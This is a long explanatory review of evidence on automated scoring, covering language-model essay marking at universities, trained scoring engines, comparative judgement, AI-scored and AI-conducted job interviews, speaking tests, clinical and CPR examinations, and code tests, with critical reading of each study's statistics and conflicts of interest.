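Averaging the marks of three markers makes the typical error 42% smaller than one marker's if their errors are independent. The models' errors correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, and at 0.90 averaging reduces the typical error by only about 3%. Part of that correlation comes from noise in the human mark, which affects every model's measured error, but the errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78 after the researchers controlled for it. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors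 were independent. They agreed with one another most closely at Manchester Met, where they matched the human markers least. A university that checks one model's marks with another could therefore mistake a shared error for confirmation that the mark is right.

Adding 3.9 marks to every essay Claude marked cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK but also raised the average error, because it meant multiplying each mark's distance from the average by between 1.4 and 2.1, which enlarged the mistakes too. A marker that can't tell good work from mediocre work keeps its average error down by staying near the middle, and stretching its marks doesn't improve its judgement of which essays are good.

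### What the models reward

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including vocabulary, sentence structure, errors and length. Human marks correlated reliably with five of them, and the models' average mark with 20. The features and the university together explained 11% of the variation in human marks and 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks. Assignments with more complex sentences tended to get higher machine marks, but sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with human marks.

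Noise in the human marks accounts for some of this difference, since no feature can predict random error. But even if the human marks were only as reliable as the 0.47 figure implies, the 11% would rise to roughly 24%, still below the figure for every model. The contrast was much weaker at Nottingham than at the other two universities. The analysis is correlational, so it cannot show that a student would gain marks by writing longer sentences. But it does give a reason to worry that the models partly reward polished academic prose where the human markers were looking for psychology.

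*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) found that the number of words in American school essays had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human scores, but only 0.42 with the scores of a typical language model. The models scored short essays higher and long ones lower than the human raters did. Whether that is a fault in the models or in the raters depends on whether the longer essays were really better.

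### Engines that learn from human marks

Engines trained on a test's own marks have done much better. The most impressive results come from the TCF, a French-language test taken for purposes such as citizenship and immigration. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 27,683 of its essays and tested them on 961 others, each rated by 9 to 55 people. Against the consensus of those raters, the engines reached a QWK of 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for individual raters. The best engine chose the right level out of six for 67% of essays, compared with 59% and 65% for two sets of randomly chosen raters.

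Since the machine and the individual raters were compared with the same reference scores, this is good evidence that the engine can match or beat one trained rater. It still made some strange mistakes. It placed some essays at the lowest level because they were full of spelling errors, though human raters had put them two levels higher for their fluency and sentence structure.

The English test company LanguageCert reported similarly strong results for its own engine. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) compared machine and human scores for 2,394 test-takers and found a correlation of 0.87 on both writing tasks. The engine's scores varied somewhat less than the human scores, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points against 6.2, and it never gave more than 28 out of 32. Any engine that minimises squared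 error and correlates with human scores at 0.87 would be expected to narrow the spread of scores by about this much.

The paper also reports that machine and human scores differed enough to need review in about 1.5% of cases, compared with about 10% for two human markers. These figures aren't comparable, as the paper notes. The 10% compares two people's marks before anyone resolves their disagreements, whereas the 1.5% compares the machine's score with the final human score, after a chief examiner has settled the difficult cases.

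The Estonian study compared both approaches on the same essays, from a national trial exam with 1,545 usable scripts. Karjus and colleagues prompted several GPT and Gemini models to score nine criteria from 0 to 3. For the five criteria about language, they also trained a feature-based engine on the human scores. The trained engine did about as well as the language models or better, with the clearest advantage in punctuation, spelling and formatting. It had a small built-in advantage because only it could give fractions of a point.

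The language models' total scores fell within the range of human scores for 46% to 68% of the younger students' essays and 36% to 55% of the older students', which contradicts the study's conclusion that they always did. The range was fairly generous. Its bottom was the sum of the lower of the two human scores on each criterion, and its top was the sum of the higher scores. GPT-4.1 gave the older students 4.7 points too many on average, on a 27-point scale.

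Some of these researchers had a stake in the outcome. France Éducation international, which runs the TCF, supplied the essays, helped fund the study and employed one of its authors. It now uses an automated engine alongside human raters. LanguageCert published the evaluation of its own product. Neither organisation would gain from publishing a failure, though this doesn't make the results wrong. Neither Corsi and colleagues nor the Estonian team had an engine to sell.

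### Does local training explain the better results?

Comparing a language test with a psychology degree cannot answer this question, because the two differ in too many other ways. Software can measure grammar and vocabulary more easily than the quality of an argument about memory research. TCF candidates also range from beginners to near-native writers, which makes them easier to rank correctly and so raises both correlations and QWK.

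Rangel and Davalos had 18 open-weight models score the same 1,000 argumentative essays from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of work by American students in grades 6 to 10. Given only a rubric, the best model reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, of 0.604. Engines that other researchers had fine-tuned on essays from the same collection reached 0.78 to 0.80, and two human raters agreed with each other at 0.745. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) reviews research with a similar pattern, in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 agreed with human scores better than the stronger GPT-4 did without fine-tuning.

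A little local data went a long way. Rangel and Davalos took the average score from the three best models, added the length of the essay, and used 100 human-scored essays to convert the result to the human scale. This raised QWK to 0.758, about the level of two human raters. Even 25 essays were enough for 0.716. In one run, the formula was:

s = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average model score) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

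An essay then got a 3 if *s* was between 2.52 and 3.43, and a 4 if it was between 3.43 and 4.08. Length alone could change the final score. If all three models gave a 3 to both a 610-word essay and a 305-word essay, the longer one would have an *s* of about 3.7 and a final score of 4, while the shorter one would have an *s* of about 2.7 and a final score of 3.

The improvement in agreement therefore does not show that validity improved. Essay length alone, with no language model, reached 0.688 after the same conversion, higher than any of the 18 models unaided. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature in consequential decisions, and recommend reporting the result for length alone as a baseline.

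Showing a model some local marks may not be enough. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 mark 50 first-year bioscience essays at a British university. In some conditions they also gave the model human marks, with or without the marker's feedback. The gains were modest and inconsistent, and the models' marks were still severely compressed. An essay that a human marked at 50 got about 16 marks more from the models, and one marked at 80 got about 13 fewer. The two studies differ in subject and essay length as well as method, but fitting an engine to local marks looks more dependable than putting those marks in a prompt.

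### Comparing essays instead of marking them

Comparative judgement avoids the mark scale. A judge reads two pieces of writing and decides which is better, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into a score for each piece. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that essay A beats essay B depends only on the difference between their scores, *a* and *b*:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

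When essays are compared in pairs, two equal essays each win half the time, and an essay that is one unit better than the other wins 73% of the time. This method suits a marker that can put essays in order but uses the mark scale badly, because the marker can't default to a middle mark when choosing between two essays.

The British company No More Marking sells this method to schools, with language models now making most of the decisions. Its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* describes the company's earlier attempts to have models mark essays directly as "underwhelming", with large and inexplicable errors. The company then ran a trial with 5,251 pupils aged 11 and 12 from 44 secondary schools. The AI's decisions matched 81% of 3,640 human decisions, according to Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment*. In the company's previous assessment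 of that year group, human judges had agreed with one another 87% of the time.

Tossing a coin would give 50%, so the AI came fairly close to the human judges without equalling them. The percentages also depend on how similar the essays in each pair were, so they can't be compared with a QWK. And the company is evaluating its own product, whose agreement rate it advertises to schools. Baumartz and colleagues describe some independent support from a 2025 study by Shibata and Miyamura, in which five language models compared pairs of essays from two collections. This mostly worked better than other ways of prompting the models.

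For its live assessments, No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the decisions and people 10%, so a person sees every piece of writing twice. Two comparisons are too few to determine one pupil's score, so the human decisions mainly serve as a check on the AI overall. But they would not reveal a preference that the AI and the teachers share, such as favouring fluent writing over accurate content.

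### Models from the second half of 2026

Two recent models may agree with human raters on school essays about as well as the raters agree with each other, without any local data. Rangel and Davalos gave 50 of their essays to four Claude models, with the same prompt and no marked examples. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 0.734, against 0.745 for two human raters and 0.610 for one of the best open-weight models on those 50 essays. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 is 0.59 to 0.85. The essays are also public, so any of the models might have been trained on them.

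Newer models were not always better. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.50 on the full 1,000 essays, below the 0.60 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. All 18 open-weight models compressed the scale, and on average the models gave 4.0 to essays that humans had given the top score of 6. It is too early to say whether the best Claude models do the same, because only about 7% of the essays earned a 5 or 6, and a sample of 50 would contain three or four of them.

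The findings from universities come from older models. The shared errors, the dependence on prompts and the sensitivity to complex sentences were found in models available in March 2026, and the bioscience results come from GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Rangel and Davalos's test of newer models used short school essays, and all four of its proprietary models came from Anthropic. It therefore doesn't show whether the latest models, from any company, can mark long coursework at Manchester Met more accurately than their predecessors did.

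## Do automated interviews identify people who will do the job well?

Researchers usually check essay-scoring software against human ratings of the same essays. Interview software allows a tougher test, because an employer can later see how well the people it hired do the job. Few published studies check job performance, however. Most compare the software's ratings with those of human interviewers, who are also far from perfect judges.

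### From a recording to a rating

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, gives a detailed account of how the American company HireVue scores asynchronous video interviews. It describes models that rate 15 competencies, such as problem solving and dependability. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue.

An applicant usually answers five or six questions and speaks for just under two minutes on each. One question asks about a time when the applicant had to adapt to a substantial change in a project, what they did and how it turned out. The scoring has three steps:

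1. Speech recognition turns the answer into text.
2. Software turns the text into numbers. Some of these simply record which words the applicant used. Another 768 come from RoBERTa, a language model that takes context into account, so "hard" is represented differently in "a hard surface" and "a hard decision".
3. A regression model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a rating for one competency.

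The weights come from human ratings of earlier applicants' answers. HireVue trained 30 people to use a five-point scale, with examples of novice, intermediate and expert answers, and at least two rated every answer. The model therefore learns to predict raters' opinions, similarly to an essay engine, and its training data contain no information about who turned out to be good at a job.

Some systems also analyse pitch, pace or facial movements. HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced the change the following January (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*). EPIC (2021), a privacy group that had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, called the company's tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias. HireVue's chief data scientist told Fortune that nonverbal data usually supplied about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with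 a lot of customer contact (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021). The chief executive said the contribution wasn't worth the concern about bias.

A newer method is to have a prompted model rate the transcript, without any training on earlier applicants' answers.

### Agreement with human raters

HireVue's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.66 on average, and at between 0.55 and 0.74 for individual competencies. The reliability of the human ratings was also 0.66, even after averaging over two or three raters, so a perfect model would be expected to correlate with them at only about 0.81. When people took a second interview about six weeks later, their two machine ratings correlated at 0.72.

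Earlier academic work found weaker agreement. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues built models of five broad personality traits from the words, voice and facial behaviour in 1,073 mock interviews. According to Liff and colleagues, those models correlated with interviewers' ratings of personality at 0.37 on average, and did only about half as well at matching people's descriptions of their own personalities. A rating of one answer against a list of behaviours is probably easier to predict than a judgement of a whole personality. The mock interviewees also had no job at stake, so they may not have behaved like real applicants.

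It is less clear that the HireVue models measure 15 different things. Their ratings of different competencies had an average correlation of 0.58. The communication rating correlated more strongly with ratings of other competencies, at 0.74, than with human ratings of communication. Separate scores for composure and teamwork may therefore partly reflect one general impression of how well the applicant tells a story. Language models may have the same problem. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a language model scored written answers from 117 people on four competencies, and those scores were also substantially correlated.

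*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) points out that agreement with interviewers does not establish that a candidate's answer justifies the recommendation. In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a study on Amazon's research website, computer scores of spoken answers correlated with human scores at 0.66 to 0.74, about as well as HireVue's. But they correlated with supervisors' ratings of the same employees' job performance at only 0.08 to 0.21, or 0.17 to 0.25 after corrections for statistical artefacts. The scores still had some value, since they explained 2.8% of the variation in performance ratings beyond what the existing tests explained.

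### Prediction of job performance

Liff and colleagues compared interview scores with job performance for 1,124 people at five American organisations. At one, they compared the scores of 259 call-centre agents with customers' answers to three satisfaction questions. At another, supervisors rated maintenance workers on a three-point scale after three months in the job. The correlations at the five organisations ranged from 0.20 to 0.27 and averaged 0.24.

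This is the best published evidence that a commercial interview-scoring system predicts performance at work. The customer ratings make it more convincing, because a supervisor may respond to the same confident manner that impresses an interviewer, while a customer with a billing problem is judging something closer to the work itself. The evidence is still limited because it comes from the company that sells the system, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance.

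The natural comparison for automated interviews is the structured human interview, in which interviewers ask every applicant the same questions and rate the answers on a fixed scale. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, reanalysed decades of research on hiring methods and ranked structured interviews highest. Liff and colleagues take an average correlation of 0.32 from that work, based on 105 estimates.

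The correlations of 0.24 and 0.32 are both uncorrected, so they probably understate how well the interviews would predict performance among all applicants. Comparing uncorrected figures is also safer, because Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had systematically overcorrected for range restriction. For the same reason, an employer should be wary of a seller that quotes only a corrected correlation.

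These figures do not show that human interviewers would have done better at the five organisations, because the 105 estimates came from other jobs and used other measures of performance. HireVue did not have people independently rate the interviews at its five sites, so human and machine ratings cannot be compared directly. To settle the question, researchers would need human and machine ratings of the same interviews, and later performance data that neither set of ratings had influenced.

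### What a correlation is worth to an employer

A correlation of 0.3 sounds weak, and for a single applicant it is. Over many hires it can still be useful. Suppose that half of all applicants would succeed in a job, and that the employer hires the half with the highest scores. If scores and performance are normally distributed, the share of hires who succeed is:

success rate = 0.5 + arcsin(*r*) / π

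*r* is the correlation between score and performance, and the arcsine is in radians. The formula comes from the probability that an applicant's score and performance are both above average, which is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π. Half of applicants are hired, so dividing this probability by 1/2 gives the success rate. With *r* at 0.3, arcsin(0.3) is 0.305, and dividing by π gives 0.097, so the success rate rises from 50% to about 60%.

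The gain is larger when an employer can be more selective. The table applies the same assumptions to several correlations.

| Correlation with performance | Success rate if the top half are hired | Success rate if the top tenth are hired |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.08 (lowest in the Amazon study) | 53% | 56% |
| 0.24 (HireVue average) | 58% | 67% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 71% |
| 0.32 (structured human interviews) | 60% | 72% |

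The difference between 0.24 and 0.32 amounts to two or three more successful people per hundred hires in the first case, and about five in the second. Some employers would accept that loss to save money. Liff and colleagues calculate that people would need 12,500 hours to rate 25,000 applicants at half an hour per interview.

If an employer rejects 500 of 1,000 applicants using interview scores that have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, about 200 of those rejected would have succeeded. A human interviewer whose ratings had the same correlation would make as many mistakes. But if many employers buy the same software, they could all wrongly reject the same applicant.

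### AI as the interviewer

AI can also conduct interviews that people then judge. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this in a field experiment with about 70,000 job applicants. Applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those interviewed by a human recruiter. More of them also started work and stayed, and those hired were no less productive than people hired after a human interview.

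In the experiment, described in the paper's August 2025 version (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), people applied for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines through the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The voice agent told applicants it was an AI, interviewed them live using the recruiters' question guide and asked follow-up questions based on their answers. Every applicant then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to make an offer.

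The main results compare 53,660 applications in the human and AI groups, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems. Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of applicants in the human group and 9.73% in the AI group, or about 87 and 97 per thousand. In the 2025 version, applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. PSG's recruiters had not expected this. About 60% of them predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*

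The findings on productivity and retention together suggest that recruiters made the extra offers because they recognised suitable people they would otherwise have missed, not because they lowered their standards. Recruiters did give AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores, mostly by rating fewer of them low and more of them medium. But if they had only become more lenient, the extra hires should have done worse. Among people who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be employed a month later.

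Jabarian and Henkel think the AI drew out more useful information because it interviewed more consistently. Human recruiters vary in what they ask and how they ask it, which adds noise to the decision. The AI varied less but still responded to individual answers. In the 2025 version, an interview was comprehensive if it covered enough of the required topics and opened and closed naturally. By that definition, 42% of AI interviews were comprehensive, compared with 39% of human interviews. That difference seems too small to explain the whole effect.

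Another possible explanation is that recruiters in the human group judged only interviews they had conducted themselves, whereas those in the AI group judged interviews they had taken no part in. Recruiters may be more generous, or more attentive to what the applicant said, when they review an interview they didn't conduct. To separate this from the effect of the AI, the researchers would have needed a group in which recruiters judged interviews conducted by their colleagues.

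AI conducted interviews, but people made every hiring decision, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well AI judges applicants. It also covered only one recruitment firm and mostly one kind of entry-level job. Staying for a month is a modest measure of success, though it matters in call centres, where replacing people is expensive. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the voice agent had technical problems in 7% of cases.

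When applicants could choose between the AI and a person, 78% picked the AI, though this may not hold for other kinds of job. Those who picked the AI had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person, so an employer that offers this choice cannot judge the AI by comparing the two groups afterwards.

The funders included the University of Chicago and Google Cloud's research programme. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended.

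### Recorded interviews and AI scoring together

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied both the recorded format and AI scoring, with funding from the Australian Research Council. In 2024 they advertised real jobs in the United States for programmers, web designers and content creators, and 3,296 people applied. They randomly assigned 2,535 applicants to a recorded interview, 94 to a live interview on Zoom and 667 to a control group with no interview. Within the recorded group, they varied whether applicants recorded video or only audio, and whether the invitation listed AI or people as the evaluators.

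The recorded format put off a large share of applicants. In the control group, 85% clicked a link to confirm their interest. In the Zoom group, 68% attended the interview, but only 40% of the recorded group completed theirs. Clicking a link takes almost no effort, so Zoom is the fairer comparison, although that group was small. Video put off slightly more people than audio. Completion was three percentage points lower when applicants were told that AI, rather than a human, would evaluate them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The applicants seem to have objected mainly to the recorded format.

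The recorded format made the applicant pool smaller without improving its CV scores. Among the quarter of applicants with the best CV scores, 40% completed a recorded interview and 70% attended a Zoom interview, almost the same as for applicants overall. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

The researchers then asked 606 people with similar skills to imagine receiving one of the invitations. Those who imagined a recorded interview rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8 for Zoom. They also guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for Zoom. Someone who thinks an employer has invited a larger share of applicants has less reason to spend half an hour on an interview.

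A commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters independently scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The AI worked from transcripts alone, using a model trained on more than 125,000 interviews that experts had rated. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and used the same rating criteria. Their scores correlated with one another at 0.66, but with the AI's at only 0.43. The two methods would therefore have produced noticeably different shortlists, and the AI's included more women and more Black and Hispanic applicants.

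About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them. Around 44% had a new job or role. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 3.9 points for the human score. When the researchers put both scores in the same statistical model, the AI figure was still 6.8 points, but the human figure fell to 0.9. Among applicants who had been unemployed, only the AI score predicted who found work.

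Avery and colleagues' conclusion that the AI predicted success substantially better than the recruiters is stronger than their evidence allows. On these two outcomes, which they had chosen in advance, the gap between AI and human scores was significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The gap was clearer for seniority, an outcome they added later, but they measured it from the applicant's latest job title, which the applicant might already have held before the interview.

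Neither the AI score nor the human score predicted well who got a new job or role. The AI score explained about 2% of the variation, which is a correlation of about 0.14, and the human score explained 0.6%.

The human scores in this comparison came from four people. Their scores for the first question correlated above 0.80 with their scores for each later one, compared with about 0.5 for the AI, and the later questions added almost nothing to their predictions. The researchers suspect that first impressions influenced how people scored the rest of the interview. If so, an employer might improve human scoring cheaply by having a different recruiter score each question.

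The largest uncertainty is how well people did the jobs they got, which nobody in the study observed. The LinkedIn outcomes record only whether they got jobs. Other employers probably interviewed many of these applicants during the year, so an AI score that measured only interview skill would also predict who got a new job, even if it did not predict who could write good software.

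## Can machines score speaking, clinical and coding tasks?

In a performance task, people do the work itself or something close to it, such as speaking English, examining a patient or writing a program. This makes it easier to argue that the score reflects what they can do outside the test than it is for an interview, where people mostly talk about their work. But a scoring engine works from a record of the performance, such as a transcript, video or log of actions, and cannot give credit for anything the record leaves out.

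### Speaking tests

PTE Academic is an English test that Pearson sells to university and visa applicants. Candidates speak to a computer, with no examiner present. They read texts aloud, summarise a recorded group discussion and respond to everyday situations. Much as in HireVue's recorded interviews, speech recognition typically turns the answer into text, software measures features of it, and a model fitted to human ratings combines them into a score. For a speaking test, the software also records when each word starts and ends, so the features can include speed, pauses and pronunciation as well as vocabulary and content.

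Suppose a candidate says 120 syllables in 40 seconds, including 10 seconds of silence. The speech rate is 120/40, or 3 syllables a second, and the rate without pauses is 120/30, or 4. Someone who says the same number of syllables in 40 seconds without stopping gets 3 on both measures. These measures separate a fast speaker who often stops from a slow, steady one, but they don't show whether a speaker stopped to search for a word, which suggests weak English, or to think about the question, which doesn't. If speech recognition software also mishears a candidate, for example because of an unfamiliar accent, the later scoring steps will assess words that the candidate never said.

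Timing can still be very informative about how well someone speaks, though a fluent speaker may say very little. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) combined several timing measures with a language model's judgement of fluency, and the combined score correlated at 0.818 with human ratings of spontaneous dialogue. The researchers decided in advance whether each timing measure should raise or lower the score and did not fit the score to the human ratings, so the correlation is less likely to depend on quirks of the data.

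Chen and Sun (2025) compared three Chinese scoring tools with human raters on an IELTS-style speaking test taken by 30 undergraduates. The 2026 paper reports correlations of around 0.85, but the tools missed detail and inflated scores, which a correlation cannot show. With only 30 students, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 is about 0.71 to 0.93.

The kind of task matters too. *Evaluating an AI speaking assessment tool* found that the program EAP Talk matched human scores well on a controlled task but less well on an uncontrolled one. When students read a text aloud, the developer knows which words to expect, but when they speak freely, the program also has to process whatever they choose to say.

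A recorded monologue also doesn't test many conversational skills, such as noticing that a listener is lost and rephrasing. AI may help test these skills without scoring them. IELTS's *Exploring the potential of conversational AI in speaking assessment* describes a trial in which an AI conversation partner got candidates at all levels to take turns and develop topics, while human examiners scored them.

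### What test-takers think of automated scoring

Most PTE candidates in two surveys approved of machine scoring. Barrow (2025) reports in *Test Taker Perspectives* that 77% of 663 test-takers considered AI marking fair, reliable and trustworthy, and 81% considered it more objective than human marking. In follow-up interviews, several people wanted humans involved, particularly for speaking. Barrow works for Pearson. The respondents had taken a trial version of the test, whose scores no university or employer would accept, and people whose visa depended on the score might have answered differently.

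For *Computer-based tests and machine marking*, Richardson, Leaton Gray and colleagues worked with Pearson to survey more than 400 candidates in 2021 and 2022. About 83% called the test fair, even though 47% had scored lower than they expected. Only 3.6% thought the AI might favour certain accents. Some candidates also complained that they could hear other people speaking in the test room, and one described candidates who waited for others to finish before recording their own answers.

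Candidates' beliefs about the engine can affect how they perform, although these opinions can't show whether the scores are accurate. Some candidates told Richardson and colleagues that they could gain marks by continuing to talk, even unintelligibly, or by reciting memorised templates. One thought they had scored above their real ability by exploiting the engine's "blind spots". The researchers could not verify any of these claims. If such tricks work, the scores partly measure test preparation. Otherwise, candidates who use them are harming their own answers. Burstein and LaFlair describe software that flags "bad faith" essays, such as those that repeat the question to add length, and a speaking test needs a similar defence.

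### Clinical examinations

Medical schools test practical skills with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a series of short timed stations. At a typical station, a student interviews and examines an actor who plays a patient, and an examiner scores the performance. The student may also write a note on the case. An engine can score the note, a transcript or a video. A transcript shows whether the student asked about allergies, but not whether they pressed on the right part of the abdomen or noticed that the patient looked frightened.

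UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas has used AI to grade these exams since autumn 2023. Shakur, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, report that the system has processed more than 7,000 student performances and agreed with human graders on 93% to 96% of individual items. Such percentages can overstate how well a system grades when almost every student passes an item, but agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was also high in one recent deployment, at 0.83 between the AI and humans, compared with 0.73 between humans.

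This is a good result for item-by-item scoring, though it comes from the system's developers, who call their figures operational observations rather than controlled measurements. Even 95% agreement means one or two disagreements per student on a 30-item checklist, and the average doesn't show which items they affect. UT Southwestern's *AI innovations in medical education* reports that AI has replaced more than 91% of human grading. Evaluators have to approve every score, but they can accept many at once, so a score can be approved without anyone watching the recording.

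Agreement can be much lower on communication. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, had 92 students in Beijing interview a virtual patient by voice. A language model and one of ten faculty members scored each interview out of 100. The median totals were 93 and 94, but the intraclass correlation, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.51. It was 0.54 for gathering information and 0.29 for communication. Some of the disagreement came from the faculty members, whose differences in strictness accounted for 52% of the otherwise unexplained variation in their communication scores. Almost every student also scored highly, which tends to lower this kind of correlation.

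In Gao and colleagues' data, the AI tended to score the weakest performances lower than the faculty did. Its totals ranged from 77 to 100, while the faculty's ranged from 84 to 99. Yet they conclude the opposite, that the AI was relatively generous to weaker students.

An engine can also produce a score for something it never observed. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4 rated 11 students' physical examinations from transcripts and notes, while physicians rated them from video. ChatGPT-4 gave higher ratings than the physicians, and its agreement with them was about zero, both on physical examination and on the total score. The sample was tiny and the model was used in January 2024, but a newer model given the same text still couldn't see what the students did with their hands.

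### When totals hide the step that matters

*Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) compared scores from GPT-4o and certified instructors for 110 people who performed cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) on a manikin. The average total was 9.4 out of 12 from GPT-4o and 9.6 from instructors who watched in person. GPT-4o and the instructors agreed closely on easily visible steps, such as calling an ambulance, but poorly on whether people pressed to the right depth and let the chest rise fully between compressions. Someone whose compressions are too shallow can still score 11 out of 12 by doing everything else correctly.

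Sensors in the manikin recorded what actually happened. The table shows the share of performances that passed on each item.

| Sensor reading | Passed by instructors | Passed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate depth | 81% | 41% |
| Inadequate depth | 52% | 24% |
| Full recoil | 78% | 36% |
| Incomplete recoil | 75% | 31% |

Park and colleagues suggest using AI as a second reader because the instructors were lenient and GPT-4o was strict. That might help with scoring depth. But neither the instructors nor GPT-4o could tell full recoil from incomplete recoil, and combining scores that were close to guesses would add little. GPT-4o's strictness may also come from the prompt's instruction to score conservatively.

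Agreement between the two could also be misleading. Their agreement on hand position was almost perfect, yet GPT-4o passed 89% of the people whose hands were in the wrong place.

The video processing explains some of these errors. ChatGPT probably sampled one or two frames a second, while people doing CPR press up to twice a second. Capturing the top and bottom of each compression at that speed would take at least four frames a second. A newer model that samples more frames might do better, but a school that owns a manikin with sensors can measure depth and recoil directly.

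Researchers can miss errors like these if they compare only average totals, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. *Evaluation of basic life support practice skills based on artificial intelligence technology* treats an AI system's scores as equivalent to examiners' scores because a t-test, which compares only averages, found no significant difference.

A record of events can also expose human mistakes. Rogers, Shiels and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Action Assurance*, had four examiners each grade 30 medical students on a virtual-reality emergency, then compared the examiners' spoken comments with a record of what the students did. The grades agreed well, but 61% of the commentaries contained a factual error. One examiner marked a student down for a lumbar puncture the student never requested. Correcting every error that affected a grade lowered the pass mark from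 46.3% to 45.2% and moved one student from fail to pass.

Rogers and colleagues also built an AI checker, which found 77% of the errors, though about 30% of its flags were false alarms. They don't want it to replace examiners. The simulator's log records that a student asked about allergies, but not whether they asked confidently or hesitantly. It also doesn't record whether they asked the child or the carer, so the researchers had to add that by hand.

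### Code and other work samples

Software can score a coding test by running the candidate's program on a set of inputs and comparing each output with the correct one. If the task is to detect palindromes, words that read the same backwards, the program should output "yes" for "level" and "no" for "table". Passing shows that the program works on those inputs, and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

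It doesn't show that the program works on other inputs. If a bug affects a share *p* of all possible inputs and the engine tries *n* of them at random, the faulty program passes every test with probability:

P(pass) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a bug affects 1% of inputs, the chance that 50 randomly chosen tests all miss it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Test designers can improve the odds of catching it by choosing awkward cases, such as an empty word or one with capital letters.

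Giving partial credit for each test passed can reward a program that doesn't work. If the task is to identify palindromes and eight of the ten test words are not palindromes, a program that always answers "no" gets 80%. A candidate with a sound method but one missing bracket may get nothing, because the program won't run. Tests can also fail correct work, for example by requiring a list in alphabetical order when the instructions didn't specify an order.

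Running the code also reveals little about whether a colleague could understand and change it, or how the candidate found and fixed mistakes. It doesn't show whether the candidate or an AI wrote the program. To judge quality, an employer needs a person or a language model to review the code against a rubric. This raises the same questions as essay marking, including whether two experienced programmers would agree and whether the model favours code that merely looks polished. A log of edits gives some evidence of how the candidate worked, but a long pause could mean careful thought or confusion.

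Other work samples also combine automatic checks with human judgment. In a simulated customer call, software can check whether the candidate issued the right refund, but someone has to judge whether they treated the customer well.

### Checkable results and judgement

Scoring a physics problem can require judgement even when there is one right answer. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, had GPT-4o and four instructors score 20 handwritten exam answers about a stone thrown from a 40-metre building. It is easy to check whether a student found that the stone lands about 70 metres away after 4.1 seconds, but harder to decide how much credit to give a student who chose the right equations and then made a sign error. Overall, GPT-4o agreed with the instructors about as well as they agreed with one another, but agreement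 fell for middling answers, where partial credit matters most.

People also agree less when they have to interpret what they see. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), experts labelled what medical students said to a simulated patient. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.84 on the purpose of each remark, but 0.56 on whether the student needed help at that point.

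A checklist can reduce disagreement by breaking a judgement into smaller questions. Tang and colleagues got more consistent scores from a detailed checklist than from broad ratings of each skill. However, they used each rubric on a different set of ten answers, so differences between the answers may explain some of the improvement.

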